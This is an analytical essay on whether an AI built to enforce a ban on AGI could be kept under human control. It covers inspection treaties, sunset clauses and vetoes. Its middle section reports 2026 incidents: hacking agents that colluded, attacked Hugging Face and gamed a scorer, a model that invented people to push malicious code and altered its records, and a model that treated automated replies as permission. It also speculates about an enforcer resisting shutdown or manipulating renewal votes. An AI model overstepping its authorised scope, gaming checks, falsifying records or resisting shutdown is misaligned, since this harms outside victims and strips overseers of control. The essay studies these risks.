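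Human enforcement avoids the risk that an AI enforcer will resist being switched off so that it can pursue its own goals. But it reduces the risk of entrenchment only as long as enforcement requires many people who answer to different governments.

### What inspectors would miss

Inspectors are slower than a machine that can break into a suspicious data centre as soon as it finds one. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and the council has to approve inspections of suspected violations. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find, but their limit is 16. A government could also hide a project while pretending to search for it.

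At first these gaps might not matter much. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would take about four months to reach the upper training limit. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 algorithms. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster about 32 years, so inspectors would have time to find the cluster if the research restrictions kept algorithms from improving quickly.

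Human inspectors would have a harder job if a dangerous model already existed when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues' plan concentrates on preventing training because, in August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research by themselves. Once a model can do that, inspectors have to check how people use it, and far fewer chips may be enough to do harm. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring would get harder as AI improved and might become impossible. An enforcing AI could read far more of this activity than human inspectors could, but its makers would have to trust its judgement about what was dangerous.

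### The talks in late 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments lacked the will for their treaty in 2025, and a year later governments still showed little sign of having it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

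Donald Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that "we won't allow that to happen" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Xi Jinping had called that summer for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said international frameworks were overdue.

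Trump and Xi met later that day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged cooperation to keep AI under human control. A treaty to prevent superintelligence would need to define it, but according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" without discussing a definition.

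An incident channel and shared testing methods are plausible first steps, since Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building measures. But the treaty they propose would require American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres. In the week of the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

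If the understanding on military AI holds, it is a greater obstacle to an enforcing AI than to human inspectors. If an AI attacked a foreign data centre without a human order, that could easily be the kind of operation Bessent said both countries had ruled out.

Slow diplomacy is a weak argument for an enforcing AI run jointly by governments, because countries that will not admit each other's inspectors are unlikely to give a machine the power to enter all their data centres. Slow diplomacy makes an enforcing AI more tempting to a single state or laboratory that thinks it can act alone, and Critch's warning about frightened rivals applies most directly to such actors.

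## Do present AI systems stay within their orders?

A government choosing between human inspectors and an enforcing AI would want to know whether capable AI does only what people have authorised. The closest thing to an enforcing AI that anyone has tested is a hacking agent, a model that works by itself over many steps to break into computers. Developers and governments run these agents against practice targets to see how dangerous they are. In the summer of 2026, some of these agents also attacked real organisations, and investigators have since published detailed accounts.

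### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, and its instructions made clear that no other route would count. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the exercise. They reached private database records and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

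Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They did the work for METR, which evaluates AI models. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

They concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the exercise. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks can't be solved in the specified way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for another way. Within hours they could work out the hidden strings, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the answer improperly. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning how the scorer worked or getting access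 to it. Many also wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared equipment or login details. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their orders. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in the reasoning that models produce before they act. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but carried on, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But Wijk and colleagues found that these reservations rarely changed what the agents did.

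No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. Among 700 people, somebody would probably have reported the attack, but nearly all these agents were copies of one model, and they often wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". Some noted that they had no obvious way to contact anyone, which a designer could fix. Others tended to report problems to the message board and treat it as the authority, which would be harder to fix. An enforcing AI made of many agents might likewise start taking its orders from itself.

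The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. But most of the others never joined the message board and probably never had to choose whether to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

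About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, switched off. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. They had so much to read that they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they admit they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and removed some technical details. The investigators say they lost nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

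The investigators also had no remit to find out how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Shortly before their work began, METR called for independent investigations that would cover both questions. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

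### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs.

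In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access. Mistakes in some of the prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in some runs agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In its technical report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, AISI calls it uncertain whether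 the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Lesser violations are common across models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models used shortcuts or forbidden actions in AISI's hacking exercises, at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Cheating in an exercise is far less serious than attacking an outsider, but these agents, too, broke clear rules to finish a task.

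In September AISI published a test based on its own incident. It put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, into a simulated internet with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack reaches its victims by corrupting software they rely on. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others.

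Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the off-switch game, a robot is safe because it waits for a person to decide, but Astra sometimes went ahead without a person's decision. If an enforcing AI did the same with an overworked official, requiring the official's approval would do very little to restrain it.

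AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation. A model may overstep more often when its actions seem to have no real effects, or it may behave better when it seems to be under test. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the attack after the testers had given it a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2 per cent rate therefore comes from a situation AISI built to bring out this behaviour, and the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

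It isn't zero outside simulations, however. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during hacking tests, after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester found similar cases in the same month as AISI's.

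### OpenAI's own ratings

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests in realistic office and browsing settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to delete data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI comparison in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, OpenAI's checks raised 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

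| Test | Conditions | How often models overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tasks (OpenAI) | Simulated everyday work | Astra 0.06% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.13% |
| Cheating study (AISI) | Hacking exercises with clear rules | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
| July incident (AISI) | Live internet, classifiers off, some faulty prompts | Mythos 5 21% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 3%, five others 0% |
| September test (AISI) | Simulated internet, classifiers off | Astra 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 0% |

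The percentage for internal tasks assumes one flag per task. The rates in the table measure different things, but they differ so much that the makers of an enforcing AI would need to know which test most resembled its work. In a year of 1,000 operations, the AI would overstep less than once at Astra's rate in the internal tasks and 292 times at Astra's rate in AISI's September test.

OpenAI and AISI also disagree about which model is worse. This may be partly because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as inclination. Astra is much better at hacking. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders,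 and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. But skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also saw unsanctioned attack activity of all kinds more often from Astra than from the older models.

The remaining difference probably comes from what each test looked for. OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed its target and had trained Astra with more attention to scope. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes new protections against unauthorised actions. These measures seem to have worked in the situations OpenAI tested, but AISI then found another where the newer model did worse. AISI warns that recorded incidents are useful for designing tests but won't reveal new kinds of failure.

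OpenAI likewise cautions that a test with no observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. AISI's July incident included 44 clean runs, but a model that overstepped in 6.6 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 44 without overstepping.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of attack AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra. The decision suggests that OpenAI still couldn't get its best models to keep to their orders after a summer of trying. People did notice the problem and act on it, while the model had no control over the decision and nobody yet depended on it.

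### What carries over to an enforcing AI

When testers remove a model's safeguards, the results are weak evidence of what customers will see. This is the usual defence of present models, and AISI rightly makes it about its July incident. The results are more relevant to an enforcing AI, which would be in much the same position as the models under test. Its makers would have to remove or loosen any filter that blocks hacking, because hacking is part of its job, and it would need the open internet to reach its targets.

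An enforcer would also probably face impossible tasks. An order to stop every AGI project on Earth would cover projects it can't find and projects in data centres whose governments won't let anyone in. In both July incidents, agents overstepped most readily when they thought no permitted route would work. The enforcer's makers could tell it to accept failure in such cases, but that would mean letting an AGI project go ahead, which they built it to prevent.

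The limits in the tests were fairly easy to state, since a tester can list the machines an agent may attack, and this made violations easy to recognise afterwards. But an AI empowered to stop AGI projects would have authority over anything that counts as one, and its overseers could have trouble telling a violation from a broad reading of its mandate.

They would also depend on records that the AI might have altered. Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in at least 96 transcripts, where agents were testing ways to fool the scorer. All the examples were small and obvious, and agents hardly ever wrote about deceiving people. But the agents expected the scorer to be the only overseer reading their records. An enforcing AI that expected officials to read its records might have the same reason to deceive those officials.

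None of these cases was an attempted takeover, and the Hugging Face agents showed little sign of wanting to survive or to rule anything. Some volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. One with a large budget left decided to volunteer after concluding that its own chances were already close to nil, and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Early on 12 July many agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process had ended their runs, and the attack then faded. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted it and waited.

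The agents did collect login details, computing power and administrator rights, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, but they did so to get a passing score. That differs from pursuing power as a lasting goal, and it makes present systems less alarming than the incidents sound. The difference would shrink if the task were longer. The ExploitGym agents had only a few days to work and no use for stolen access after their runs ended, whereas an enforcing AI charged with preventing AGI for fifty years would have a use for it throughout.

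Researchers have also tested whether models comply with orders to shut down, and the results vary with the model and the wording of its instructions.

Better training may solve much of this before anyone could build an enforcing AI. Its makers would have a strong incentive to train it to respect its limits, and the improvement OpenAI measured between two successive models is encouraging. But they would still have to decide when the training had worked. They couldn't rehearse a worldwide campaign of raids in the real world, so they would have to rely heavily on simulations, and an AI that could find hidden data centres might well recognise a simulation.

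## Would a sunset clause end its power?

If tests can't establish beforehand that an enforcing AI will follow its orders, its makers can still try to limit how long a mistake would last. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date, or when a set condition is met, unless somebody renews it. Goertzel gave his AI Nanny at most 200 years, which he admitted was a "somewhat arbitrary number". When a critic asked what would happen afterwards, he replied that he had no idea and that this was the point, since people would by then have two centuries of research to draw on.

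Another critic asked what would happen if researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years. Goertzel accepted that everyone would have to wait the remaining 180 years and recommended patience, because nobody would be dying in the meantime and life would be pleasant. His answer depends on the Nanny having abolished disease. An AI that only stopped AGI projects would leave people dying at roughly the present rate of 60 million a year, or more than 10 billion over 180 years, though nobody knows how many of those deaths a superintelligence could have prevented.

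Goertzel suggested that the Nanny could be relaunched if the hard problems were still unsolved, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. This fits badly with the goals he had written, which require the Nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years but don't require that AI to be safe. If nobody had learned to build a safe one, a Nanny that kept to its goals would hand control to an unsafe one, and people would probably be unable to relaunch anything. A relaunch is possible only if the Nanny may keep control, or return it to people, when no suitable successor exists. If it may keep control, it could stay in power for as long as it judged every candidate unsuitable.

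### The successor

One of Althaus's readers, jimrandomh, pointed out in 2011 that the Nanny's successor would be one of the threatening technologies the Nanny has to prevent. The successor can't be left until the last day, because preparing it would take research and prototypes. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that Goertzel had probably meant to forbid only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement".

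Shulman's reading removes the contradiction, but someone must then authorise the project. It would be the only lawful AGI project, and the Nanny would use its unmatched enforcement power to protect it from competition. If the people who configured the Nanny chose who ran the project, they could give themselves the right to build AGI that the ban denied to everyone else. If the Nanny chose, its goals would favour a successor that acted as the Nanny would have.

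The exception would also have to start long before the term ended. If building and testing the successor took 30 years, the ban would be over for one project by year 170, and a leak from that project could help everyone else start their own. Goertzel wanted his Nanny to have a strong inhibition against raising its own intelligence quickly, so it would be poorly suited to supervise the work, which would require judging a machine more intelligent than itself.

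### Three ways to end a term

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* distinguishes between delaying the singularity until a set time, until set conditions are met, and permanently. Makers who want an enforcing AI's power to end could design the AI to expire unless someone renews it, to hand over to a successor, or to stop when a condition such as proof of safe AI is met.

If the AI's power expires unless renewed, governments or voters decide whether it continues. The great advantage of this design is that a deadlock ends the power. But the AI could keep running after the law lapsed, so engineers would have to build the expiry into the equipment. They could make the AI's chips require a new cryptographic permit every month and keep the signing keys in several countries. If too few countries signed, the chips would stop. The keys would have to be out of reach of an AI designed to break into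 other people's computers, which would have a reason to look for them if it resisted being switched off.

The AI might be able to win a renewal vote using only true reports. An AI that watches every laboratory will always know of some suspicious activity, and it could report more of it in the months before the vote. Voters would have little else to go on unless they had kept inspectors of their own.

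In the handover design, whoever certifies the successor judges whether the old AI's term is over. The old AI could influence this judgement more directly than in the other designs, because its makers would probably need its help to build and test its replacement. Helping could also let it pass on its own goals. Its power physically ends when its robots, passwords and surveillance feeds pass to the new AI. If both have control for a while, they can fight or make a deal. If neither does, a hidden AGI project can go unpoliced for a few days. A handover also leaves the world with an equally powerful ruler, so it protects people only from faults of the first AI that the second doesn't share.

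A clause that ends the ban once AI is proven safe sounds the most sensible, since it ties the ban to its purpose, but its condition might never be met. Mathematicians are unlikely to prove that a large neural network is safe, so a panel of experts would have to weigh the evidence. Most of that evidence would come from building and testing advanced systems, which the enforcer exists to prevent. The enforcer could block the necessary experiments as dangerous, perhaps correctly. It might also be the only adviser able to understand any results. Meanwhile, developers would press the panel to accept weak evidence so that they could start work.

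The panel's decision would have a physical effect only if the AI's permits depended on it. If the panel couldn't agree, the AI would stay in power. This is a serious disadvantage compared with a power that expires unless renewed, because experts on AI safety seldom agree on important questions. The makers could combine the two, so that the power ended early if the panel was satisfied and otherwise on a fixed date.

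They would also have to word the AI's goal carefully. An AI that wants to prevent AGI until 2080 gains nothing from still being in charge in 2081, so it has little reason to interfere with a vote on renewal. It also has no reason to care what it leaves behind, and might make its last years easier by wrecking every advanced chip factory in the world. If its goal were to prevent AGI for as long as its mandate lasted, it could achieve this by getting the mandate repealed early.

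### What has happened to temporary powers

Goertzel wanted the Nanny to protect people "not forever, but just for a while". Richard Kennaway, another of Althaus's readers, called this a standard anti-pattern of politics, in which governments introduce a temporary measure for an emergency and the right time to repeal it never arrives. He gave the example of British income tax, which Parliament renews every year when it expires.

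Britain's income tax has ended once for a long period. William Pitt introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France, and Parliament abolished it in 1816, a year after the war, "by popular demand", according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*. Robert Peel brought it back in 1842, again as a temporary measure. In 1853 William Gladstone, as chancellor, planned for it to expire in April 1860. But in 1860 the costs of the Crimean War led him to raise the rate from 7 to 10 pence in the pound instead, according to Tax Adviser's *Permanently temporary*. He fought the 1874 election on a promise of repeal and lost. If Parliament is late renewing the tax, the government can keep collecting it for up to four months.

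Income tax now provides about a third of government revenue, and its survival is good evidence that people keep a power they have come to depend on. But it is poor evidence that they can't get rid of such a power, because a tax doesn't let the government silence members of Parliament who oppose it. Ministers also have to ask Parliament to renew the tax every year, which is a real constraint on them.

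The German Enabling Act of March 1933 had no such constraint. It let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution, and it was due to expire on 1 April 1937. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had banned or broken up every other party. A parliament of Nazi supporters renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943, and it remained in force until Germany's defeat.

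The Act would also end early if another government replaced the one then in office. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the Nazis' conservative coalition partners, resigned from the cabinet in June 1933. His resignation arguably brought a different government into office, but nobody in a position to enforce the clause made that argument.

Germany's parliament had passed similar laws before, twice giving the cabinet broad emergency powers during the hyperinflation of 1923. One law ended within weeks because the coalition changed, and the other expired on schedule in February 1924. The cabinets of 1923 couldn't arrest the deputies who might refuse them an extension. An enforcing AI that could only inspect data centres would be more like those cabinets, but one that could also read politicians' messages, seize their computers and disable their party's servers would be more like the cabinet of 1933, at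 least if somebody chose to use it that way.

American surveillance law has a longer record of sunset clauses in a working democracy. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its sections to expire. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Legal Analysis of the Reauthorized Patriot Act (CRS)* (2006). The other two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders to hand over business records. Congress repeatedly extended them, along with a 2004 power to watch suspected foreign terrorists who had no known link to a group.

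In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect telephone records in bulk. The controversy held up the next renewal, and all three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored them a day later with new limits. Liu (2021) reports in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that they lapsed again on 15 March 2020 and that Congress still hadn't renewed them a year later.

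After this lapse, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told two senators that the FBI had stopped using the powers for new investigations, and complained of "critical gaps". But the law let the government keep using them for investigations begun before the deadline, and for offences or "potential" offences that had begun or occurred by then. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, an analysis of the original deadline, notes possible disagreement over whether a potential offence includes a future crime. An enforcing AI with the same exception could keep using its powers almost indefinitely, because it would have opened an investigation into every laboratory in the world before its term ended.

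Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has lasted longer and matters more to the agencies that use it. It lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. The government claims that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Congress had renewed it on time since 2008. Then, in June 2026, Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared Pulte would use the information against Trump's opponents. The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, as AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports, and section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

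Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired. A court had approved another year of it in March, and Congress had written the law so that collection could go on until that approval ran out. The approval lasts until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired. Companies that refuse to hand over messages still risk fines of $250,000 a day. In November the new director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. As of 20 November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted a renewal before the new Congress met, according to Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates were holding out for major reforms,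 such as requiring a warrant.

The officials who want section 702 renewed also control much of what Congress knows about it. The court that approved the collection in March reportedly objected to how FBI analysts were searching for Americans' messages. The government was due to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. In late October two senators accused it of hiding the ruling to secure a renewal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. An enforcing AI could similarly hide its mistakes from the people deciding whether to renew it, and there might be no legislator with access to the relevant records.

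The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the closest parallel in purpose, because it tries to stop most of the world from building something dangerous. It came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they chose indefinite extension without taking a vote. This was hardly a seizure of power, since many members valued the treaty. But countries without nuclear weapons, which had wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, gave up a bargaining tool because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty run out.

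Other powers have lapsed because the people voting on them had reason to fear or doubt them. After 2001 Canada gave police the power to arrest people to prevent terrorism and judges the power to compel testimony, with both powers set to expire after five years. Police hardly used them, and Parliament refused to renew them in 2007 but restored them in 2013. The American law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expired for good in 1999. By then investigations had damaged presidents of both parties, and neither party was keen to renew the law.

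Colorado passed a sunset law in 1976 to close agencies at set intervals unless the legislature renewed them, and more than thirty other American states soon passed similar laws. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies, often with reforms, and those they closed were mostly small boards with few defenders. Several states dropped the system because the reviews took so much work.

An enforcing AI would have some powerful defenders, since the people who configured it would benefit from it and frightened governments might depend on it. It would also make enemies. A sunset clause would have its best chance if some of those enemies had a vote on renewing the AI's power and the AI had no way to coerce or harm them.

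### How long a renewable power would last

Suppose an enforcing AI has five-year terms and a 95 per cent chance of renewal each time, whatever happened before. The chance that it survives ten renewals is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Since 5 per cent of renewals fail, it would serve an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 terms, or 100 years. The average is high because a few enforcers would last for centuries. The power would have a slightly better than even chance of ending within 70 years.

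| Chance of renewal each time | Chance of surviving ten renewals | Average life with five-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 years |
| 80% | 11% | 25 years |
| 90% | 35% | 50 years |
| 95% | 60% | 100 years |
| 99% | 90% | 500 years |

Shorter terms help if the chance of renewal at each vote stays the same. With yearly votes and a 95 per cent chance each time, the average time the AI keeps its power falls to 20 years. But frequent votes can become routine, which makes renewal more likely. If British income tax had faced a 5 per cent risk of lapsing at one vote a year since 1860, its chance of surviving until 2026 would have been about 1 in 5,000, so the risk at each vote must have been far smaller.

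Not knowing the chance of renewal makes a long life more likely. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 91 or 99 per cent, which still averages 95. The expected life is about 56 years at 91 per cent and 500 years at 99 per cent, so the average is roughly 278 years.

The calculation also assumes that every vote is honest. Suppose each term carries a 2 per cent chance that the AI or its configurers gain control of the decision, after which renewal is certain. If they don't, the chance of renewal is still 95 per cent. In any term, the power has a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent and a 4.9 per cent chance (0.98 × 0.05) of ending. The chance that it eventually becomes permanent is 2 ÷ (2 + 4.9), or about 29 per cent. For the makers, preventing that loss of control matters far more than choosing between a five-year and a ten-year term. A 50 per cent chance of honest renewal would cut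 the risk of permanence to about 4 per cent, because the power would usually end before anyone gained control of the decision.

### The race when the term ends

An enforcing AI that did stop on the announced date would create a different danger, because everyone who wanted to build AGI would know when to be ready. Before that date, they could legally build power stations, buy chips for ordinary uses and hire mathematicians. On the first day without the ban, each project would have to assume that its rivals were starting too, and that spending six months on safety tests would give them a six-month lead.

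The first systems built after the ban could also be far more powerful than anything people had studied. Suppose the enforcer limits training runs to a fixed size for 20 years while the computing power available for other work doubles every two years. When the ban ends, someone could immediately try a run 1,024 (2¹⁰) times larger. Without a ban, developers would have approached that size gradually and might have seen smaller systems misbehave first.

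Supporters of making the non-proliferation treaty permanent used a similar argument in 1995. They feared that some governments would prepare weapons programmes if they expected the treaty to expire. A fixed end also weakens threats of punishment, because a state caught cheating in the last month may face only a month of sanctions. This would be less of a problem for an enforcing AI, which could disable a forbidden project immediately. But it could not stop preparations that were legal unless its mandate covered them too, and a mandate that covered power stations and mathematicians would be very broad.

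The approaching race would become the main argument for another term. At each vote, the rivals would be better prepared than ever, and the AI's warnings about them would be accurate. People who thought the ban had been a mistake might still vote to renew it because they feared what would happen as soon as it ended. But if those who configured the AI had an exempt AGI project, or knew from its surveillance how far behind everyone else was, they might be happy to let the term end and win the race.

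A gradual end would reduce the shock. If the permitted size of a training run doubled every year for the last ten years of the term, developers would cover the same factor of 1,024 while the enforcer was still monitoring them, with about a year to study each new generation. But somebody might build an AGI before the ban was over, so the enforcer's makers would have to decide which steps needed approval and who could halt the increase. Any halt would need its own time limit, or it would become another way to make the ban permanent.

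The AI's powers could also end one at a time, starting with the most dangerous. It might lose its authority to use force after ten years, to disable computers after fifteen, and to monitor after twenty. For the last five years, it would report forbidden projects to human police, and governments would learn whether they could enforce the ban themselves while the AI still helped them find projects.

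## Could human vetoes stop it?

A sunset clause takes effect on a date set years earlier, but people with a veto can act as soon as they notice a problem. They might have a veto on each of the enforcing AI's actions, on changes to its mandate, or on whether it keeps running. Each kind leaves different gaps, and none works against an AI that has stopped obeying.

### What people would be vetoing

Suppose an enforcing AI decides that a company's encryption software is helping hidden AGI projects, and prepares to wipe the company's servers. If officials can veto each action, they can block this plan. But the AI can come back the next week with a plan to cut off the company's electricity, so the officials have to keep blocking new attempts against the same company. They also judge only what the AI proposes. If it overlooks its maker's own laboratory, they have nothing to veto. And they may approve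 500 raids that each look reasonable but together give the AI control of most of the world's chip factories.

People with a veto over changes to the mandate could stop anyone, including the AI's configurers, from adding encryption or opposition newspapers to the list of bans. But they would have nothing to veto if the AI claimed that the existing wording already covered encryption. The veto could also make mistakes hard to correct. If the drafters had mistakenly banned a harmless branch of medical research, a single veto holder might be able to keep the ban in place.

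One of Althaus's readers, jimrandomh, called the AI Nanny's openness to correction a "security hole", but he thought it might work if the AI took suggestions only from a trustworthy group of exceptionally good thinkers who stayed sane and kept their values into extreme old age. A mandate veto would put a similar group between the AI and anyone trying to persuade it. Veto holders with fixed terms wouldn't have to live for two centuries, but whoever appointed their successors could gradually take control of the mandate.

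A veto on continued operation is an off switch. It is the best protection against an unforeseen failure, because its holders don't have to identify which raid or clause is causing the trouble. But it won't bring back the encryption company's servers, and it stops justified raids along with wrongful ones. People who had come to depend on the AI would also tolerate a lot before using the veto.

### Goertzel's rule about majorities

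Goertzel's rule against actions whose result a strong majority "would oppose, if they knew about the action in advance" works something like a veto, but the AI predicts whether people would object instead of holding a vote. Because Goertzel wrote the rule as an inhibition rather than a ban, the AI might go ahead despite predicted objections if its other goals mattered enough.

There are good reasons to design the rule this way. Announcing a raid would give the target time to hide, and nobody could hold a worldwide referendum on every suspicious data centre. The prediction also covers everyone on Earth, whereas officials with a veto might consider only their own country.

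However, the AI would be checking itself, and jimrandomh's objections about presentation, complexity and piecemeal plans show how much freedom that gives it. It could describe the same raid as disabling an illegal superintelligence project or as cutting the power to a building where 3,000 people work, and the rule doesn't specify which description to use in its prediction. Most people would have no opinion on a plan to rewrite the software that balances a continent's electricity supply, and the AI could count that as a lack of opposition.

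The AI could gain control of a country's ports by taking over the cranes, then the customs records and then the tugs, giving a plausible reason each time. The rule's wording partly addresses this, because it refers to the result of an action, and people would oppose the result of the whole sequence. But no single step has that result, and the AI would decide which steps belonged to one plan.

Real votes have all of these problems too. Governments word referendum questions to suit themselves, and voters approve treaties they haven't read. But in a real vote, opponents can describe the proposal in their own words and point out what the small steps add up to. A predicted vote has no campaign, and the people who would have objected may never learn that the AI considered the question.

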